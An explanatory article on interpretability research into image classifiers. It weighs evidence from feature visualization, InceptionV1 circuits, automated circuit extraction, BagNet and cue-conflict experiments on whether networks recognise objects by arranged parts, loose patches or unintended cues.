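# Do image classifiers build their categories from the parts we expect?

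## What it would mean for a classifier to build a category from parts

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "car", "fork" or "Pomeranian". Convolutional neural networks became the standard method after one won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Engineers train such a network by adjusting millions of numerical weights until its answers agree with the photographs' labels. They don't write its rules by hand, so they have to discover afterwards what rule it learned. It may be the rule a person would give, that a car has wheels with windows above them, or it may depend on something that merely appears with cars in photographs, such as asphalt.

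### From pixels to class scores

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network that is small by later standards, which makes it a convenient example. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The first layer has 96 units. Each unit tests for one pattern using a grid of weights that covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colours. The network multiplies these weights by the values in a patch of the image and adds the products, replacing a negative sum with zero. It repeats the test at every second pixel across the image, and the resulting grid of responses is the unit's feature map. (Many papers call a unit a "filter", "channel" or "neuron".) The network then keeps only the largest response in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, and the first layer passes on 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 responses.

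For the second layer, those maps are the image. Each second-layer unit has a small grid of weights for every one of the 96 maps below it, so it can respond to a combination, say a horizontal edge above a vertical one. Three more layers repeat the operation on the maps beneath them. The fifth ends in 256 maps of only 6 by 6 responses, 9,216 numbers in all. Two layers that connect every input to every output follow, and then one class score $S_c$ for each category $c$. A last formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

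$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

A first-layer test covers 7 by 7 pixels. A fifth-layer response depends on a much larger region, called its receptive field, because each layer takes input from a neighbourhood of the one below. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre of this field in a bell curve, and that the pixels with real effect fill only a fraction of it.

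A unit has a separate weight for each relative position in the maps below. The same wheel response can therefore count toward a car in the lower half of the unit's grid and against one in the upper half. Training may or may not produce weights that differ by position in this way.

### The expectation, and the three claims inside it

*Inceptionism*, a blog post by three Google engineers (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), describes the usual expectation. Developers train a network on many examples and hope it learns what is essential to the category. A fork, for example, needs a handle and two to four tines, but can have any shape, size, colour or orientation. The handle and tines are intended parts, the components that designers expect the classifier to use. An unintended cue is anything else the classifier uses because it accompanied the category in training, such as the arm attached to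 the dumbbells in the same post.

"The network recognises forks by their tines" sounds like one claim. It contains three, and people often run them together.

The weakest claim is that a detector exists, meaning that some unit or combination of units in the network responds to tines and little else. A looser version requires only that tines be decodable, meaning that an outside observer could apply some formula to a layer to tell whether tines are present, whether or not the classifier uses that information.

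A stronger claim is that the classifier depends on the tines, meaning that removing them changes the fork score. A classifier's reliance on a cue is how much its answer changes when someone removes or alters that cue. A classifier can have a tine detector without relying on tines to recognize forks, because the detector may serve some other category or none.

The claim about arrangement is that the classifier's decision also depends on where the parts lie relative to one another. Tines at the end of a handle would count as a fork, but a handle beside a heap of loose tines would not. A classifier could rely heavily on every intended part and still ignore how they are arranged.

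An experiment by Zeiler and Fergus shows that, in a real network, the first two claims can hold for different features of the same image. They slid a grey square over a photograph of a car and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the car's body, but the probability was most sensitive to the wheel, so looking only at the strongest feature map would have identified the wrong cue.

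Later writers have formalized the distinction between information that a network contains and information that it uses. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest requires only that some formula can recover information about the feature from the layer. The fifth requires that intervening on the feature changes the network's behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth that the explanation predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to. They warn that a network need not use a feature just because the feature has a good description in words. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), an audit framework for classifiers that infer a drone's intent, separates the same steps and notes that high accuracy may come from correlates of the intended property or from static cues. Some philosophers include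 both conditions in the definition of a feature. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a "feature" is a match between something inside the model and something outside it, and the model must also use that match for its task. This definition is reasonable, but it means that a unit that fires on wheels is a wheel feature only if the model also uses that match.

### Three car classifiers with the same test score

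Three hypothetical classifiers are tested on photographs of cars on roads, dogs on sofas and bicycles against a plain wall. Each classifier ends in a single car unit, and each detector below that unit outputs 1 when its pattern is present and 0 otherwise.

The arranged-parts classifier adds 1 for windows in the upper half of the view and 1 for wheels in the lower half, and subtracts 1 for either in the wrong half. The loose-parts classifier adds 1 for windows and 1 for wheels wherever they are. The road-and-shine classifier adds 1 for asphalt and 1 for glossy paint. All three then subtract a fixed threshold of 1, and negative totals become zero, as in any such network.

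| Image | Arranged parts | Loose parts | Road and shine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a road | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog on a sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bicycle against a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car on a road, wheels pasted above the windows | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Matt-painted car on a lawn | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Polished steel crate on a road | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The top three rows are the test set. All three classifiers score 100% on it, and they would still do so with a million more photographs of the same kind, because wheels, windows, their arrangement, asphalt and gloss always appear together. Their rules give different results only on the lower rows, which no test photograph resembles.

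Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in a small experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Their training images showed stars in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. At least three rules sort these images perfectly: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and location. Their network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes. The network was fully connected, and they point out that a convolutional network's design would rule out this particular shortcut, but the argument about test sets does not depend on the type of network.

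Full-size networks show something similar. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier, differing only in their random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% correct on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. So networks trained to the same score can learn different rules. Unlike the imagined trio, the copies did not match picture by picture, as any two disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary photographs. The experiment also doesn't show whether the copies differed in their use of parts or in something else.

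Finding a wheel unit in one of the three car classifiers does little to show how it builds the category, because even the road-and-shine classifier needs a wheel unit for its bicycles. The grid of weights from the wheel unit to the car unit is more informative. It is positive below and negative above in the arranged-parts classifier, positive everywhere in the loose-parts classifier, and zero in the road-and-shine classifier. Silencing the wheel unit, a procedure known as ablation, gives part of the same information. The car response drops from 1 to 0 in both part-based classifiers and doesn't change in the third. Because ablation has the same effect on both part-based classifiers, an observer needs the spatial pattern of the weights, or the picture with the wheels on top, to tell them apart.

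This is harder in real networks, because wheel information may reach the car score by many routes and through many layers. Where a network checks how parts are arranged also depends on its design. ResNet-50 averages each of its last feature maps over all positions before it computes the class scores, so any check on where the wheels are has to come before the averaging.

### Looking through a unit's favourite photographs

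The simpler way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and rank them by the unit's strongest response to each. The highest-ranked photographs are the unit's top-activating images. Researchers usually keep nine and crop each to the receptive field of the strongest response.

For the car units above, the method gives three identical sets of nine pictures of cars on roads. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out that if a picture of a bird on a branch excites a unit, the cause may be the bird or the branch. They add that the top nine pictures may show only one of several kinds of thing that excite the unit.

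Zeiler and Fergus tried to identify what caused the response within each crop. They kept one strong response, set all others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations backwards towards the pixels, using a record of which position had the largest value in each 3-by-3 region during the forward pass. This produced a faint picture of the structure behind the response. For one fifth-layer unit, the nine crops seemed to have almost nothing in common, but the projections highlighted the grass in their backgrounds.

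These pictures suggested early on that units match parts. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the second layer responded to corners and to edges with colours, and the third to text and to textures such as mesh. The fourth layer had units for dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had units for whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

They also tested whether the network responds to the same part in a similar way across photographs. They took five frontal pictures of dogs, masked the same part in each, and recorded whether masking raised or lowered each number in a layer's output. They then measured how often the direction of change differed between two pictures. At the fifth layer, this rate was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly placed masks. At the seventh layer, the rates were much closer, at 0.068 to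 0.069 for the three parts and 0.073 for random masks. They thought this might be because the upper layers were distinguishing between breeds.

The experiment used only five dogs. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) objected that claims about parts in this early work rested mostly on casual inspection of a few images, and they set out to test such claims quantitatively. Even read generously, the dog experiment bears only on whether the network registers eyes and noses consistently. It doesn't show whether the dog score depends on these parts, or on their being in the right places.

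### Making an image that excites a unit

The other way is feature visualization, in which a computer constructs an image to order. Let $a(x)$ be the response of the chosen unit to an image $x$, and let $R(x)$ be a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural. The aim is the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \bigl(a(x) - R(x)\bigr)$$

The procedure resembles training turned around: the weights stay frozen and the pixels change.

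1. Choose the target: one response, a unit's whole feature map, or a class score.
2. Start from an image of random noise.
3. Run the image through the network and compute, for every pixel, how the target would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker.
4. Move all pixels a small step in the direction that raises the target, and a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty.
5. Repeat until the response reaches a set level or a set number of steps has passed.

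With step sizes $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, Nguyen and colleagues write the update as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, were among the first to apply this to ImageNet classifiers. Their penalty was the sum of the squared pixel values times a constant, and they started from a blank image instead of noise. They maximised the class score $S_c$ rather than the softmax probability $P_c$, because lowering the scores of the other classes is enough to raise the probability of "car".

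Without the penalty $R$, the optimisation finds fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but looks meaningless to people. One common penalty, total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. Another method leaves out $R$ and disturbs the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive the disturbance build up. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) ran 2,560 steps, and at each one shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They also adjusted the image's frequencies (its coarse and fine wave patterns) instead of separate pixels, which reduces the noise.

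Researchers still use this method. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied a version with 1,000 steps to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. A vision transformer exchanges information between all regions of an image instead of sliding small tests across it. In MobileNet, a small convolutional network, they saw edges in the early layers, then honeycombs and grids, then textures resembling fur and eyes. *VITAL* (2025) proposes a newer variant, and the 42 participants in its user study found its pictures of ResNet-50 units easier to interpret than those of existing methods.

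An optimised image is useful because everything in it either raised the unit's response or satisfied the penalty. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe the advantage as separating the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely accompany those causes. The pictures for the three car units should finally differ. Optimising for the road-and-shine unit should produce gloss and asphalt with no wheels, since a wheel adds nothing to its response. The loose-parts unit should yield scattered wheels and windows, and the arranged-parts unit should yield windows above the wheels.

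The last two are hard to tell apart in practice. An image optimised for "bell pepper" often contains several pieces of pepper scattered over the frame, and Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may have learned only local pieces, such as shiny green skin, or it may be easier for the optimisation, which changes pixels independently, to add another piece than to compose one whole vegetable. A stricter penalty gives more coherent pictures, but if it comes from a model of real photographs, where cars usually stand on roads, a road in the picture may come from the penalty and not from the unit.

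### Four views

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such pictures, and four views recur. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue in *Zoom In* that layers assemble objects from parts in their proper places, and that with patience one can trace this assembly in the weights. Others think that local patches are enough, so that a classifier can add up small textured regions while making little use of the overall shape. A third view is that categories often rest on unintended cues, because the classifier uses whatever separates the training photographs, whether or not it is a part of the object. Geirhos and colleagues support this view with cases such as a network that fails to recognise cows away from grass. Some researchers distrust the pictures themselves as evidence, because a picture of a unit can look like a part while the unit does something else on ordinary photographs.

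## The view that layers assemble objects from parts

The case for this view comes mostly from one network, InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier that Google engineers designed in 2014. Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, spent thousands of hours studying its individual units and the weights between them. They reported finding circles built from curves, dog heads built from eyes, snouts and fur, and cars built from wheels and windows, where they had expected a mess. They call such a structure a circuit, which is a set of features in successive layers and the weights that connect them. They wrote that one can "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights".

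"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" makes three speculative claims: that networks contain features a person can understand, that the connections between these features can also be understood, and that similar features and connections form in different networks. The second claim matters most for the question of parts, because the weights on the connections show how the next layer uses a unit's response.

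### A small map for every pair of units

Let $a_i(x,y)$ be the response of a lower unit $i$ at position $(x,y)$. The response of a unit $j$ in the next layer is then

$$a_j(x,y)=\max\Bigl(0,\; b_j+\sum_i\sum_{u,v}W_{ij}(u,v)\,a_i(x+u,\,y+v)\Bigr)$$

where $b_j$ is the unit's bias, a constant that training sets along with the weights. For many InceptionV1 units, the offsets $u$ and $v$ cover a 5-by-5 grid. The weights between one lower unit and one upper unit are therefore a square of 25 numbers, which Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, display as a small picture. If unit $i$ responds to wheels, a positive number in the bottom row means that a wheel below the centre raises the response of unit $j$, and a negative number means that it lowers it.

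These positions are relative to the image region the unit covers, so a template with windows above wheels fits a car anywhere in the picture.

InceptionV1 often has a narrow layer between two wide ones, which compresses the channels before the 5-by-5 weights apply. To produce the published maps, Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together, which leaves out the intermediate step that sets negative values to zero. Voss and colleagues show with an example that multiplying weights across layers can mislead. Some units respond to the boundary between a finely textured area and a smooth one, whichever side the texture is on. Fine texture raises their response in one context and lowers it in another. These effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so fine texture appears irrelevant to units that depend on it.

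The maps are also only as reliable as the labels on the units they connect. If a "wheel" unit also responds to something else, the map is a template for that too.

### Curves from shorter curves

The best-studied circuit is in an early layer named mixed3b. Ten of its units respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit to a different orientation. Their main inputs are cruder curve units and line units from earlier layers.

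The weights from a crude curve unit to a mixed3b unit of the same orientation are positive along the arc that the mixed3b unit responds to, and slightly negative or zero around it. The mixed3b unit therefore responds most strongly when short curves lie all along the arc and each runs in the arc's direction. The weights from crude units of the opposite orientation are negative along the arc. If the orientations differ only slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc that better fits the crude unit's orientation. The whole pattern rotates with the preferred orientation from one member of the family to the next.

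A unit that merely counted short curves would have about the same weight at all 25 positions, but these maps are far from uniform. Combining the short curves also makes the response more selective. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues found in *Curve Detectors* (2020) that the crude units respond weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees, while the mixed3b units do not respond to it.

### Dog heads that face left or right

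About a hundred of ImageNet's categories are dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many units for dogs. One circuit for dog heads spans four layers. In the first three layers, it has two mirrored paths, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The paths join in the fourth layer.

1. At each stage, both paths contain matching units, for example a unit for a head with a neck that faces left and another for one that faces right.
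2. Negative weights run between the paths, so a strong response in one lowers the response in the other.
3. Within a path, position matters. The weights from a head unit to a head-with-neck unit are positive only on the side where the head belongs.
4. A later unit has positive weights from both paths and responds to a head facing either way. The positive regions extend from the centre in different directions for the two paths, so that the snout ends up at the same point in both cases.

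A simplified version shows what the negative weights do. Let $l$ and $r$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. The two paths compute $L=\max(0,\,l-r)$ and $R=\max(0,\,r-l)$, and the joined unit computes $L+R$. This sum is 1 for a head that clearly faces one way ($l=1$, $r=0$ or the reverse) and 0 for a set of features that fits both directions equally well ($l=r=1$).

Olah and colleagues point out that training could have produced a much cruder unit, one that responds to heads facing any direction by ignoring the positions of eyes, fur and snout and "just looking for a jumble of them together". They were surprised that it didn't. But they add in a note that more direct routes also lead from the parts of a head to the later head units, bypassing the left and right paths. They give no figure for how much of the response arrives by each route, so some of it may still come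 from detecting a jumble of parts.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) provides some independent support for the two paths. It uses a method that splits a layer's mixed responses into separate features, and reports features for left-facing and right-facing animals in layer mixed4b that connect to later features for fluffy white dogs and for dog legs.

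### Windows above wheels

The car circuit most closely matches the usual idea of building objects from parts. Olah and colleagues describe unit 447 in mixed4c, a middle-to-late layer of the network, as a car detector that responds to windows at the top of its 5-by-5 grid and wheels at the bottom. Their diagram shows the weights connecting it to three of the hundreds of units in the layer below.

Three inputs are a small selection, so Voss and colleagues examined a car unit without selecting particular inputs. At each position of the grid, they combined all the lower units according to their weights and optimised an image to excite that combination. The resulting pictures broadly show windows above wheels. Because the method produces one picture per position, it would miss a second, unrelated thing that affects the unit at the same position.

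A simplified car unit, adapted from the earlier arranged-parts and loose-parts classifiers, shows the arithmetic. The inputs are again a window unit and a wheel unit that respond with 1 or 0, but the bias is now −1.5. In the arranged version, windows score +1 in the upper half of the grid and −1 in the lower half, and wheels score the opposite. In the loose version, either part scores +1 anywhere.

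| Input | Arranged unit | Loose unit |
|---|---|---|
| Car: windows above, wheels below | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| The same parts upside down | −1 − 1 − 1.5 = −3.5, becomes 0 | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Windows above, no wheels | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, becomes 0 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, becomes 0 |
| Car with another car's wheels above it | 1 + 1 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, becomes 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5 |

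Both units need two parts to activate, because the bias cancels the input from any single part. Only the arranged unit distinguishes an upright car from an overturned one. But because it requires a particular arrangement, it also misses the lower car on a two-deck transporter.

Without the negative weights, parts in the wrong half would score 0 instead of −1, and the upside-down car would total −1.5 and still give no response. The negative weights add a margin, which matters once a unit has hundreds of other inputs. If road and glossy paint together contribute 2, the upside-down car gives 0.5 without the negative weights, just as the upright car did. With them, the total is −1.5 and the unit does not respond. Real responses also vary in strength. If the window unit responds to a row of shop windows with 2 instead of 1, the arranged unit gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 even though there is no wheel.

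The circuit becomes harder to follow after mixed4c. In the next layer, mixed4d, the car feature spreads over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than having a unit of its own. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and suggested that it saves units, and that a later layer can still separate cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. These units are polysemantic, each with several unrelated meanings, so a weight between two of them has to be read in many ways at once.

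The published circuit ends well before the class scores. Several layers and an averaging step lie between unit 447 and those scores, and ImageNet has no category named "car", only types such as "minivan" and "sports car". Voss and colleagues noticed that in networks with such an averaging step, the weight maps of the last few layers form horizontal bands. Weights like these can hardly separate left from right, but they can still separate above from below, which would be enough to detect windows over wheels. But that doesn't show that the score for "minivan" depends on the check in mixed4c.

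### Seven arguments for a curve detector

Olah and colleagues know that a label like "curve detector" is easy to apply, and they offer seven arguments for this label. *Curve Detectors* gives the details, mostly for one unit, number 379 in mixed3b.

1. **Optimised images.** Images optimised to excite the unit always show curves, even when the optimisation also rewards variety.
2. **Photographs.** Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image crops by hand without seeing the unit's responses, and the labels "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve" separated cleanly by response strength. Many of the strongest crops were clocks. A further analysis of which lower units had caused each response pointed to the curves in them.
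3. **Drawn curves.** Simple drawings at the right orientation excite the unit by up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness make little difference, and sharp angles excite it less than smooth arcs.
4. **Rotation.** When the researchers rotate a picture, one unit's response fades as that of the next unit in the family rises.
5. **Construction.** The weights into the unit describe a way of detecting curves.
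6. **Use.** The later units that take input from it respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces.
7. **Rebuilding by hand.** The researchers wrote their own weights for a curve detector, without copying the trained ones, and obtained units that behave similarly.

The last and most demanding argument comes from a network built only from the researchers' account of the curve circuit. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, slides for a 2020 talk, describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared these artificial units with InceptionV1's on drawn curves and found that they approximated InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations. If the account had left out something important, the artificial network should have behaved differently.

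The evidence is imperfect. The researchers estimate that curves and imperfect curves account for only 55% of unit 379's total output on photographs, and they attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve can also shift the unit's response by several standard deviations. Still, few units in any network have been studied this closely.

For dog heads and cars, the published evidence is thinner.

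| Argument | Curves | Dog heads | Car unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | yes | yes | yes |
| Photographs | yes, with hand labels | yes | not described |
| Artificial stimuli | yes | proposed, with a 3D model | not described |
| Rotation through a family | yes | not described | not described |
| Construction from weights | yes | yes | yes |
| Use by later units | yes | yes | traced, into units mainly for dogs |
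| Rebuilding by hand | yes | no | no |

This is awkward for the view, because a curve isn't a part in the sense that a wheel is. The evidence is strongest for curves, which few people would be surprised to find, and weaker for the objects in dispute. Olah raises the problem himself in his slides with a dog-head unit, which might instead detect snouts over a large receptive field, or a kind of fur found only on heads. He answers with the optimised image, which combines snout, eyes and fur in one overall structure. But Olah and colleagues concede that the optimised image for their pose-invariant dog-head unit has an impossible geometry, so it can hardly show whether the parts must be in their proper places.

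One test of the dog-head circuit goes beyond the seven arguments. According to Olah's slides, removing the unit for a right-facing head with a neck caused the network to misclassify animals that face right. This is evidence that the network depends on the unit, and also that the unit is sensitive to how parts are arranged. A photograph and its mirror image contain the same parts, so a unit that ignored arrangement should matter equally for classifying both. The evidence isn't conclusive, because small details such as the slant of fur also differ between mirror images, and the slides give no error rates.

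### How much three circuits can support

The researchers chose these circuits because they were clear and striking, and three good examples aren't enough to show how common the pattern is. Olah estimated that InceptionV1 has about 10,000 units and that the team understood about 3,000 of them "quite well", including roughly 80% of those in early vision. The early layers hold only about 1,000 units, so the team understood around a quarter of the units in the later layers, where whole objects would come together. Progress was also slow, as the team expected to spend a week on the ten curve units but spent months.

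It is also unclear whether other networks contain the same circuits. Olah and colleagues found curve units in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1, but described this evidence as anecdotal. They did not make this comparison for the dog-head or car circuits.

The small weights are a more serious gap, I think it fair to say on the toy unit's arithmetic alone.

 

The diagrams show each unit's few large weights but leave out its many small ones. Suppose the toy car unit had 40 more inputs, each adding 0.1 for some aspect of a street scene. Together they would add 4, raising the overturned car's total from −3.5 to 0.5. The large weights would still show the template of windows above wheels, but the unit would respond to an upside-down car on a street. Voss and colleagues write that they don't know how much the small weights contribute, but they suspect that the contribution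 could be important.

Olah and colleagues reasonably reply that claims about circuits are easy to refute, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do. The rebuilt curve units pass such a test, and removing the right-facing unit is a rougher test. They describe no comparable experiment for the car unit. Together, the three circuits are good evidence that ordinary training can produce units that check where parts lie, but they don't show how often a classifier's answers depend on such checks.

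### Circuits that a program extracts

Tracing by hand doesn't scale to whole networks, and researchers have since automated the search. *EXP-CAM* (2025) describes the shift from manual inspection to a program for language models, and then to similar programs for vision. The newer methods cover many more than three categories. They also tend to be used to answer a different question from the one Olah and colleagues studied.

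Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start from one photograph and select the units whose response to it ranks in the top 1% across the dataset. They then work forward layer by layer, setting each unit to zero and recording how much the response of each unit in the next layer drops. They keep a connection if the drop is unusually large and the two units share enough of their top-activating images. For ResNet-50, zeroing all the units in the circuits they found lowered the average class score from 17.17 to 6.41, while zeroing the same number of random units lowered it only to 15.66.

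The classifier evidently depends on these units, but not all of them stand for parts. The method found 17 circuits for a photograph of a scoreboard, including one for flags and one for the sky behind the scoreboard. It did find a wheel circuit shared by tanks, minibuses and moving vans, which is the kind of reusable part that the view predicts. How the wheel combines with other parts is harder to see, because the method reduces each connection to a single number, the drop in a unit's response, which doesn't show where a wheel counts. The requirement that units share top images may even make assembly from parts harder to find, because a wheel unit could respond most strongly to photographs of bicycles, while a car unit responds most strongly to photographs of cars.

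Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a different weakness. Swapping a few of the example photographs that such programs rely on can produce a quite different circuit. To fix this, they repeat the search 1,000 times, with a 60% chance of deleting each example on every run, and keep only the channels that the search selects almost every time. They then zero all other channels and test whether the remaining network still recognises the category. For ResNet-101, the stable circuits kept 34% of the channels and scored 95% on ImageNet. Ordinary circuits kept 70% of the channels and scored 83%, and the full network scored 78%.

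For "digital watch", the stable circuit kept channels for watch faces and dials and dropped many that responded to hands and wrists. This fits the hope that the network identifies the category from the object itself. But the score counts only photographs of the category in question, so a reduced network that answered "digital watch" to everything would score 100%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are difficult for classifiers, the full network scored 7% and the stable circuits 94%. Much of this gain could come from suppressing competing categories. Also, a small set of channels that is enough to produce the answer may respond to dials and digits in any arrangement.

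Results for vision transformers are similar. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) kept fewer than 10% of the connections in one and still obtained near-perfect accuracy on the target category. Repeated searches for the same category found circuits that overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means identical. They attribute the incomplete overlap to redundancy in the network. The nodes in these circuits are large computational blocks, not detectors for parts. The researchers find circuits by comparing each photograph with a copy that keeps the background but not the object, which by design steers the search away from background cues.

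Changing the parts in the picture is a more direct test. *HullProbe* (2026), which is mainly about ship classifiers, includes an experiment on a classifier of car types. The experimenters replaced one part of a car with the same part from a different type and recorded whether the classifier's answer changed. To control for the visible traces of cutting and pasting, they also swapped in parts from another car of the same type. After this correction, the windows and roof had by far the most influence, and the wheels had almost none. Wheels may be a poor guide to the type of car, so the result doesn't mean that a network could tell cars from dogs without them. The experiment also didn't test the effect of arrangement, because each new part went where the old one had been.

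## The view that local patches are enough

A photograph that contains a tyre, a headlamp and a strip of chrome usually shows a car. Like the loose-parts classifier in the earlier example, a classifier could therefore add up evidence from small patches of the image and answer "car" without checking that the tyre is below the window. This view is compatible with a network containing units that respond to windows above wheels, as long as those units contribute little to the final answer.

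Researchers can show fairly easily that small patches contain enough information to classify most photographs. They still disagree about whether ordinary networks rely on such patches, which is harder to show.

### A network that cannot assemble objects

Before deep learning, some of the most successful image classifiers used a "bag of features". A program matched each small patch of an image to the closest entry in a vocabulary of typical patches and counted how often each entry occurred. The classifier received only the counts, so it had no information about where the patches were in the image.

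Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a modern version called BagNet by modifying ResNet-50. Receptive fields in ResNet-50 grow mainly because many units apply 3-by-3 filters to the maps below. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of these filters with 1-by-1 filters, which combine different maps at a single position. They kept just enough 3-by-3 filters for a response in the last layer to depend on a square 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image.

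For each such patch $p_n$, the network computes a list of 2,048 numbers, $f(p_n)$. It multiplies them by the weights $w_c$ for category $c$ to get the patch's evidence for that category, and then averages over all $N$ patches:

$$S_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_c\cdot f(p_n)$$

A patch contributes the same amount to this average wherever it is and whatever the other patches contain. BagNet's output therefore can't depend on whether a wheel is below a window unless both fit into one patch. Brendel and Bethge note that an image of five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle would.

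BagNet still does well on ImageNet. The table below shows top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the five highest-scoring ones. Brendel and Bethge reported the results for 17- and 33-pixel patches. The other two come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018).

| Network | Patch size in pixels | Top-5 accuracy |
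|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 by 9 | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 by 17 | 80.5% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 by 33 | 87.6% |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 92.9% |

With 17-pixel patches, BagNet roughly matches AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. But a patch can contain more than texture. A 33-pixel patch spans about a seventh of the image's width, enough for an eye, a beak or a whole car in the distance, and the network can use the arrangement of features within it. The result shows that a classifier can name most ImageNet photographs without relating distant parts to each other.

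The patches with the most evidence included some parts we would expect, such as the beaks of flamingos and the keys of typewriters. But BagNet often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

### Do ordinary networks add up patches too?

Brendel and Bethge looked for signs of the same strategy in networks with no limit on their receptive fields. If a network simply adds up evidence, then masking several distant patches together should lower the score by the sum of the drops from masking each one alone. With $x_{-i}$ for the image without patch $i$ and $x_{-\text{all}}$ for the image without any of them, this means

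$$S_c(x)-S_c(x_{-\text{all}})=\sum_i\bigl(S_c(x)-S_c(x_{-i})\bigr)$$

VGG-16, an older convolutional network, nearly satisfied this equality for patches more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated from it more, which suggests that they combine distant regions in ways that addition doesn't capture.

VGG-16 also stayed fairly accurate on scrambled photographs. Brendel and Bethge scrambled them with a texture-synthesis program that keeps the overall statistics of a network's features but changes where the features occur. The network's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of these images very hard to recognise. The program doesn't work with ResNets, so the result may not apply to them.

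When Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that BagNet-17 weighted most heavily, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading category fell to 0.26. Masking the squares chosen by the best of four standard methods, which had access to ResNet-50's own weights, reduced it only to 0.38. The two networks evidently depend on similar regions of the image. This doesn't show that they combine those regions in the same way, because a network that assembled a face from eyes and a snout would also do worse if those parts were masked.

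### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks rely more on shape or texture by using images in which the two conflict. They made these images with style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant.

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories. For objects without a characteristic surface, such as bottles, the texture picture showed many of the same object crowded together. All four networks in the experiment had classified all of these pictures correctly. The researchers combined the pictures into 1,280 cue-conflict images, and ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons. The table leaves out answers that matched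 neither cue.

| | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

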